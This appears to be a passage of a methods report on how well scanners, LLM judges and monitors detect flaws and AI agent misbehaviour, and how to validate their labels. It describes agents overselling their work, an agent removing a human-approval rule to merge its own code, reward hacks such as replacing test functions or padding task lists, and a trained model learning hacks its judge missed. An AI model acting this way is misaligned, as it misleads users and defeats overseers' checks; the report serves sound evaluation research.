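Reviewers of the test set could see the scanners' output. Mohl and colleagues say that some flaws would have been difficult or impossible to find without it. Flagged transcripts came with an explanation that pointed to the problem, and the grades on unflagged ones suggested there was nothing to find. As the previous section explained, review that isn't blind can inflate both recall and precision. Nobody graded the same transcripts blind, so the size of the effect here is unknown.

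Mohl and colleagues also confirmed few flaws. They wanted about 100 of each kind to estimate recall, which they noted could mean reading 1,000 transcripts at 10% prevalence. Even though they favoured flagged transcripts when choosing which to read, they confirmed only 62 cases of answer leakage, 20 unclear formats, 19 guessable tasks and 10 tool failures. With so few tool failures, GPT-5.4's recall of 0.74 on them has an interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

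The weighting also makes these results somewhat less certain. GPT-5.4 and the either-flag rule caught the same nine confirmed tool failures, so the same weights would give them equal recall, but their reported recalls are 0.74 and 0.78. The reported recall, specificity and precision also imply that tool failures occur in about 3% of transcripts for GPT-5.4 but about 6% for Sonnet 4.6, although the transcripts are the same. The weights may therefore differ between scanners, so differences of a few points between columns mean little.

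Low recall also weakens a test that Mohl and colleagues propose for passing a benchmark. If a scanner finds nothing in about 120 transcripts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% contain the flaw. This assumes the scanner has 50% recall, which they call conservative. In their results, Sonnet 4.6's recall was below 50% on all four flaws, and GPT-5.4's was below 50% on one. Supporting the same claim would take about 240 transcripts at GPT-5.4's 25% recall on unclear formats, and about 350 at Sonnet 4.6's 17% recall on tool failures.

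The scanners found real problems in widely used benchmarks. In one SWE-bench Verified task, an agent searched the project's history, found the maintainers' later fix, and copied it, including the comments. GPT-5.4 flagged the run, and a reviewer gave it the highest grade. Mohl and colleagues recommend using scanners to find such cases and to choose which transcripts people should read, but they doubt that scanners can prove a benchmark free of flaws.

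### Real coding sessions

MALT and the benchmark study both used transcripts from tests. In 2026, another group of researchers looked at 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. Some came from *SWE-chat*, a growing public collection of sessions from open-source developers, and the rest were the researchers' own.

The researchers searched for two behaviours. An agent *oversells* when it gives the user a better impression of its work than the evidence supports, for example by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. It *evades monitoring* when it weakens a check on its work without permission. In one session, an agent removed a rule requiring human approval, merged its own code and then restored the rule. The researchers classed behaviour as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe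 evasion in 1.9%.

The search had several stages:

1. Claude Fable drafted detailed rules for each behaviour, and the researchers edited them.
2. They ran a judge with these rules on 100 random sessions, read some of the cases it flagged as severe, and corrected the rules. They also compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of sessions they had labelled by hand.
3. They had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe flag and decide whether to overturn it, then revised the rules again after reading the disagreements.
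4. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

The researchers gave extra scrutiny only to severe flags, because they particularly wanted to avoid false accusations. They describe no systematic check of the sessions the judge cleared, and report no recall or specificity. The small labelled set may have included some cleared sessions, but at a rate of 2%, even 100 random sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each behaviour.

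The rates are more likely to be too low than too high, because the second model could overturn a flag but could not add one for a severe case that the judge had missed. The rules also required strong evidence before the judge could call a case severe. Omissions were harder to catch than false statements, because the judge had to search a whole session to establish that a required review never took place.

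The measured rates could be too high, because two language models can raise the same false alarm and a transcript may not show that the user had accepted a shortcut. If a third of the remaining severe flags were wrong and the judge had missed no severe cases, the true rate of severe evasion would be about 1.3%. If all the flags were right but the judge had found only half of the severe cases, the rate would be 3.8%.

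Reading 300 randomly chosen cleared sessions would have narrowed this range. If none of them contained severe evasion, missed cases would be below about 1% of sessions and, assuming the judge's flags were right, its recall would be above roughly two-thirds.

The choice of sessions matters at least as much as the judge's errors. One user's sessions contained almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had set unusually detailed review rules that an agent could break. The other users' cases amount to about 1% of all sessions. Many sessions had no review process for an agent to evade, so the rate among sessions that did have one must be higher than the overall 1.9%. The researchers warn against using their figures to compare AI models, because each model worked on a different selection of tasks.

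### Official guidance on checking a scanner

Government institutes in Britain and the US have published non-binding advice on analysing transcripts from AI agent evaluations. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* summarises the guide by Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from both institutes, METR and other organisations. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the same guide as a collection of lessons from the evaluators' own projects.

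Dubois and colleagues recommend running the scanner first and then choosing transcripts for people to label. These should cover successful and failed runs, uncertain verdicts and every category the scanner can assign. For a rare behaviour, they suggest starting with a broader scanner. For example, to find agents that cheated by looking up answers online, an evaluator can flag every use of the internet and have people review the flagged cases. The evaluator then has to weight the results, as before.

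According to the guide, reviewers should ideally not know what the scanner decided or what result the researcher hopes for, and researchers who check their own scanners should read the transcripts in random order. Mohl and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the guide, broadly followed it when they developed their scanners, but they let reviewers see the scanner output on the test set. The guide also recommends using several reviewers when a judgment is subjective. In the benchmark study, reviewers discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed, although Mohl and colleagues admit that people could reasonably disagree about what counted as a flaw.

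Some searches are much easier than others. In the guide's own example, Dubois and colleagues replaced the keyword search for refusals described earlier with an LLM scanner, and report an F1 of 0.998 on 400 transcripts. One researcher labelled the transcripts alone because judging refusals was fairly objective, whereas recognising a tool failure requires knowing how the benchmark should work. Despite the near-perfect score, the original definition of refusal missed some behaviour of interest. While reading the results, the researcher noticed agents that gave up by claiming a task was impossible, and widened the definition to include them.

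In its own search for cheating, CAISI began with "overzealous" reviewer models that flagged too much, because people could remove false alarms later but might never learn of a missed case. One way to make the models overzealous was to give them the intended solution and ask them to flag any successful run that solved the task differently. Information about intended solutions also made the models more reliable, particularly on hacking puzzles, where they had often mistaken legitimate methods for shortcuts. Such information might also have helped with some of the misunderstandings in the benchmark study.

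The guide leaves open how many transcripts people should label. Dubois and colleagues chose a quarter of their dataset, but the number of events in a fixed share depends on how common they are. A random quarter of the worked example would contain about 25 cheating transcripts at a prevalence of 1%, and two or three at 0.1%.

They also advise rechecking the whole scanner whenever the model behind it changes, since two models can apply the same rules differently. CAISI stores its human labels so that it can reuse them for these checks. Evaluators can use old labels to test whether a new scanner still catches familiar kinds of cheating. But newer agents may cheat in ways that no stored transcript contains, so evaluators also need to label some of the new agents' transcripts.

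## When does an AI evaluation have complete ground truth after all?

If an evaluation runs inside software that the evaluator controls, a program can sometimes check every run for the event, including runs that no detector flagged, without anyone reading the transcripts. The evaluator can then calculate recall from counts instead of estimating how many events the detectors missed.

Suppose the evaluator defines cheating as opening the file that holds the answers, and the test environment logs every file an agent opens. A script could check all 10,000 logs in seconds. But an evaluator should treat labels as complete only if they meet five conditions:

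1. The evaluator has a full record of whatever defines the event.
2. A person or program checks every unit, without relying on the detectors.
3. The checker's error rate is far below the prevalence.
4. Any planted events resemble natural ones.
5. The definition matches the behaviour that the evaluator is worried about.

The script could easily measure something other than what the evaluator cares about. Suppose 70 of the 100 cheating agents opened the answer file and the other 30 found the answers on the web. If detector A caught 62 of the 70 and 18 of the 30, its recall is 89% for opening the file but 80% for cheating.

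An evaluator can draw a random sample and label all of it without looking at the detectors' output, as Mohl and colleagues' reviewers did for nearly all of the development set. The labels could then be complete for that sample, even if nobody has read the other transcripts.

### How accurate does the checker have to be?

Even a small error rate in the checker matters when events are rare. The table shows the effect of three error rates in the worked example, assuming that the checker recognises all 100 real events and that its mistakes are unrelated to A's.

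| Clean transcripts wrongly labelled | False events | Share of labelled events that are false | A's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% | 73% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% | 79% |

A checker that correctly labels 99% of clean transcripts therefore halves A's measured recall. If its error rate on those transcripts is a tenth of the prevalence, A's measured recall is still seven percentage points too low.

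Errors that the checker shares with A have the opposite effect. If all 99 false events were transcripts that A had also wrongly flagged, A's recall would appear to be 90% and its precision 64%, instead of 80% and 29%. This could happen if the checker and A were both language models with similar prompts.

To show that its error rate is below 0.1%, a checker must label about 3,000 clean transcripts without a mistake. It usually takes less work to have a more careful reviewer recheck every transcript the checker labelled as an event, which is 199 transcripts in the first row of the table. This removes false events but can't recover real ones that the checker missed.

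A checker that is accurate enough for one study may not be accurate enough for another in which the event is rarer. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model to answer medical questions and used a larger model to judge whether its answers agreed with a doctor's. People agreed with the larger model on 48 of 50 judgments. Suppose the larger model was wrong in the other two cases, and that it mislabels 4% of answers whether or not they contain the event. If a quarter of the answers contained the event, about 11% of the labelled events would be false. If only 1% did, about 80% would be false.

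### Replaying what the agent did

Some coding benchmarks look for reward hacking with held-out tests, which the agent can't see. They count a program as a hack if it passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones, though an honest attempt with a bug can produce the same result. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites the benchmark EvilGenie, whose developers note that these labels misclassify some honest but wrong solutions as hacking. Another benchmark, SpecBench, counts the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, although its developers report that deliberate exploits cause little of that gap.

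Kezendirane built a test environment that can separate the two. An agent must compare customers' orders with delivery records, and it sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise this score dishonestly by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. The agent has only ten tools, with no access to files or a command line, and the environment logs every action.

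To label a run, a program repeats the logged actions in a fresh copy of the environment and confirms that every result is the same. It then looks for either kind of manipulation, undoes any it finds, and recalculates the score. If the score falls, the manipulation worked. Three scripted runs show why the last step is needed.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders done correctly | Score after undoing any manipulation |
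|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders but made mistakes in three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Did three orders and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Did three orders and removed the other three | 100% | 50% | 50% |

A hidden test of correctness gives all three runs the same result, so it would label the honest failure as a hack. Of the 60 runs in the main experiment, 14 contained an attempt at one of the two manipulations, and 29 were honest failures whose visible score was higher than their real progress. If the labels had come from the gap in scores, around two-thirds of the "hacks" would have been honest failures.

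The replay labels let Kezendirane measure false alarms on honest failures directly. A small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 4 of the 14 attempts with one prompt and flagged none of the 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it caught 13 attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure.

Complete labels don't make up for a small sample, though. The 95% interval for Gemini's recall is 39% to 84%, and the one for its false-positive rate on honest failures is 1% to 15%. If hacks made up 1% of runs and the rest were honest failures, its precision could be anywhere from about 4% to 39%, even with recall held at 9 out of 14.

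A simple program with two rules caught all 14 attempts and flagged one honest failure. But its rules were the definitions used to produce the labels, so a near-perfect score was almost guaranteed. Kezendirane treats the program as a reference rather than a competitor to the monitors.

#### An exploit that the rules left out

The agent can also raise its score by adding easy orders to its list and completing them. If it has finished two of four required orders, its score is 50%. Completing two added orders that nobody asked for raises the score to 67%. Kezendirane calls this *scope padding*. It recorded scope padding separately from the two main manipulations and did not mention it in the rules or the monitors' prompts.

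In a later experiment with another agent, 288 runs ended with a submitted report. The agent attempted one of the two main manipulations in 4 of them and scope padding in 9. Labels based only on the rules for the two main manipulations would therefore have missed 9 of the 13 attempts, even though the program had checked every action in every run. Most of the padding failed to raise the score. The labels can't show whether the agent was trying to cheat or was confused about the task.

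Most real agents can do far more than use ten tools, so a complete record is harder to obtain. Kezendirane notes that when METR tried to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, it found that the monitoring can miss some of what the agents do, and evaluators can't label an action by replaying a log that doesn't contain it.

### Correct labels for the wrong definition

In Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, every label was correct but the definition was too narrow. They trained a model to solve programming problems using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. The prompt mentioned that a function called "run_tests" would check the model's solution. If the model wrote its own function with that name, that function replaced the real tests.

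Wong and colleagues counted an answer as a reward hack only if the model replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. They then used these labels to screen the training data, so the model learned nothing from any answer labelled as a hack.

| Did the model replace the tests? | Did it solve the problem? | Did it pass its own tests? | Label | Screened out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
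| Yes | No | Yes | Reward hack | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Attempted hack | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct, with attempted hack | No |
| No | Yes | Not applicable | Correct | No |
| No | No | Not applicable | Incorrect | No |

The screening removed every reward hack, yet hacking still took over in four of ten training runs, compared with all ten without any monitoring. The model could still earn a reward for an answer that both solved a problem and replaced the tests. Training on those answers made replacing the tests more common, including on problems the model couldn't solve.

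The narrow definition would also distort a detector's score. If a monitor flagged every replaced test function, each flag would count as a false alarm whenever the solution was correct, even though these are the cases that signal trouble.

Kezendirane avoids this by counting every attempt as a positive, whether or not it raised the score, because a monitor's job is to flag attempts. In the main experiment, 12 of the 14 attempts succeeded, and counting only those 12 led to the same conclusions. Evaluators can report results both ways whenever attempts and successes are easy to tell apart.

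### Do planted events resemble natural ones?

A detector's recall on planted events may be a poor guide to its recall on other events. Kezendirane used a script to produce 25 runs with scope padding and compared them with 25 honest runs that had the same number of unfinished orders. Gemini flagged none of the padded runs under any prompt, although most of its explanations mentioned the extra work. The small Llama monitor flagged all 25 padded runs, and it flagged none of the honest runs when it saw only the action log.

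All 25 of the small monitor's explanations were wrong, although its detection looks perfect. It claimed that the agent had removed required orders, when the agent had added unnecessary ones. The reported 95% interval for its recall, 87% to 100%, treats the 25 runs as separate pieces of evidence, but they all came from one script and are closer to one event repeated 25 times. If an agent padded its list differently, the monitor might not misread it in the same way.

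Some evidence suggests that artificial and natural hacks differ. Kezendirane cites work by Lichen Li, Hengguang Zhou and colleagues, who found that monitors trained on hacks requested by a prompt often fail to recognise hacks that arise during training. Wong and colleagues had a similar problem with a model that learned to invent facts while being trained to write biographies. To detect the inventions, they used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It caught 68% of the cases in a dataset prepared in advance but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

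Even natural examples can go out of date. When Wong and colleagues penalised the coding model for hacks that an LLM judge detected, the model learned to write hacks that the judge missed. On three training runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in the training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers. A fully labelled set of the earlier hacks would not have revealed these drops.

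An evaluator with even a few natural events can test whether the scripted ones resemble them. Here, the evaluator could compare the 25 scripted runs with the nine in which an agent padded its list without a script. If a monitor caught all the scripted runs but only three of those nine, the evaluator should not use the scripted result as an estimate of recall.

### Labels from known security flaws

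Researchers who test language models on software vulnerabilities have many confirmed cases, because developers record the flaws they fix. But evaluators also need to know which code has no flaws, and the available labels often don't show that.

#### Only vulnerable code

Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, asked four language models whether functions from real software contained a security flaw. Every function did, so no answer could be a false alarm. Precision was therefore 100% by construction, and accuracy was the same as recall.

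All 451 functions in the test were flawed, so a program that flagged every function without reading it would have scored an F1 of 1.00. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 440 of them and scored 0.99. The models also had to explain their answers, and these explanations are better evidence because a program couldn't explain the flaws correctly just by flagging everything. People graded a sample of 251 functions and found that Haiku had correctly identified and explained the flaw in 93.6% of them. Haiku can evidently recognise many real flaws, but the test can't measure how often it would report a flaw in safe code.

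The missing negatives also make one of the main findings hard to interpret. When Lira and colleagues added the code of other functions that the target function calls, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 74% to 54%. They conclude that the extra context made the model worse. The context might instead have made the model less likely to flag any code, in which case it would also have raised fewer false alarms on safe code.

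The original dataset contains each function before and after developers fixed it. Running the models on the fixed versions would have provided a comparison. Fixed code could still contain another flaw, so the evaluator would need to check whether the model was reporting the flaw developers had removed.

#### Known flaws in one test, warnings in another

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities, then separately ran the tools on 24 software projects that developers were still working on. For these projects, they counted warnings and false positives but rightly did not report recall, because nobody has a list of all the flaws in them.

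Of 6,442 warnings sampled from the live projects, 5,896 were false, so about 8% were right. The share of false warnings varied greatly between tools. The lowest for any tool was 9% on C or C++ projects and 32% on Java projects.

An evaluator shouldn't calculate F1 from recall on the known vulnerabilities and precision on the live projects. The two figures describe different code, and a tool might find a much smaller share of the flaws in the live projects than of the known vulnerabilities.

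The precision figures also depend on who checked the warnings. Li and colleagues labelled them with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had people validate a sample of the labels. But Codex was also one of the tools they tested. If it made the same mistake when writing and checking a warning, the warning would count as correct. The human checks reduce this risk, particularly if they cover enough of Codex's own warnings.

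#### Flaws that somebody reported

Companies can also build a test from their own records. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes a test built at Airbnb with flaws from outside researchers who reported them for a reward, security firms hired to attack the company's systems, and Airbnb's own engineers.

The test relied on the fact that a flaw must be in the code just before developers fix it and gone just afterwards. A language model received a description of each flaw and looked for it in both versions. If the model found the flaw only in the earlier version, the case went into the test. This produced 49 cases in which an agent searched existing code. In another 40 cases, the agent reviewed the proposed change that had introduced the flaw.

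These labels are convincing for the flaws they include, but they inherit the biases of the three sources. Flaws that gave users access they should not have had were heavily over-represented. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri adjusted the mix by sampling and acknowledge that their choice was partly subjective, but sampling cannot add kinds of flaws that are missing from all three sources.

The filters probably removed some difficult cases too. They dropped flaws without a recorded code fix and cases where the language model couldn't clearly see the change from vulnerable to safe. A flaw that a model can't recognise even with a description is likely to be hard for a detector without one, so leaving it out would make the detectors' recall look higher.

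Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri report only recall, because their list of flaws is incomplete and an unlisted finding could be a real flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the listed flaw in nine of the searches through existing code, but reported an average of five other problems in each. In one case, the listed flaw exposed private messages, but Sonnet reported missing access checks in five related parts of the same service. All five reports could be genuine.

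Even recall depended on the task. GPT-5.5 found 21 of the 40 flaws in proposed changes and Sonnet found 13. In existing code, Sonnet found 35 of 49 flaws and GPT-5.5 found 30. Neither gap was statistically significant, so these figures don't establish which model is better at either task.

### Does a good score carry over to other data?

A detector that does well on one fully labelled dataset can do badly on another. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets on reward hacking into one benchmark and tests six language models on 5,021 items from six of those datasets. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled items.

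Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long transcripts of agents using tools. The table compares accuracy on these two with accuracy on the other four for every model that Quan and colleagues tested on all six.

| Model | Accuracy on the other four datasets | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 96.1% | 80.2% | −15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.9% | 82.5% | −13.4 |
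| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 81.2% | −10.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.3% | 76.2% | −12.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 73.6% | 83.0% | +9.4 |

The four strongest models lost 10.7 to 15.9 points, and their recall fell further, by 25 to 28 points. The combined score would therefore badly mislead an evaluator who wants to search agent transcripts.

The comparison can't show that tool use makes hacking harder to detect, because the datasets also differ in their tasks, transcript lengths, kinds of hacking, whether someone told the model to hack, and how their labels were verified. Quan and colleagues caution that a dataset with more labelling errors could look harder simply because correct verdicts count as mistakes when the labels are wrong.

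The definition of a hack also varies. RH-Detect counts as reward hacking the MALT transcripts in which an agent hardcoded its answers, whereas METR left those transcripts out of its main test of monitors. The two tests measure different things, even though both draw on MALT.

Quan and colleagues left another gap by excluding anything longer than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Their totals imply that all 153 excluded items came from MALT, more than a quarter of the 572 transcripts chosen from that dataset. If long transcripts are harder to judge, the true drop in accuracy could be larger than reported.

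Quan and colleagues trained a small model as a detector on five of the six datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training raised its AUROC on five of the six but lowered it from 0.87 to 0.73 on School of Reward Hacks. A version trained on multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on new questions of the same type and 0.49 on free-form answers, which is no better than guessing.

The benchmark also has roughly equal numbers of hacks and clean examples. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest false-positive rate, at 2.2%, and its accuracy implies a recall of about 89%. At a prevalence of 1% and with the same error rates, its precision would be about 29%, the same as detector A's.

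### Which estimates do the labels support?

Labels that are too incomplete for one measure can often support another. The table shows what each source of labels can support, assuming the individual labels are accurate.

| Source of labels | What is complete | What is not | Justified estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged actions | Every use of the exploits that the rules define | Other exploits, unlogged actions and the agent's intent | Recall and precision for the defined exploits in that environment |
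| Hidden tests | Whether each solution passes | Whether a failed solution was dishonest | The rate of failure, but not the rate of hacking |
| A random sample read in full, without detector output | Every event in the sample that reviewers can recognise | Events that leave no visible trace | Recall and precision, with intervals that reflect the number of events |
| Planted events | The planted cases | Natural events, including any in the supposedly clean runs | Recall on that type of planted event |
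| A set containing only known flaws | The listed flaws | Safe code | Recall on the listed flaws, but not precision or F1 |
| Checked warnings from live projects | The warnings that people or programs checked | Flaws that no tool reported | Precision |
| Reported and fixed flaws | The confirmed cases on the list | Flaws that nobody reported or that the filters removed | Recall on flaws like those reported |
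| Several datasets combined | A label for every item | A shared definition and standard of checking | Separate results for each dataset |
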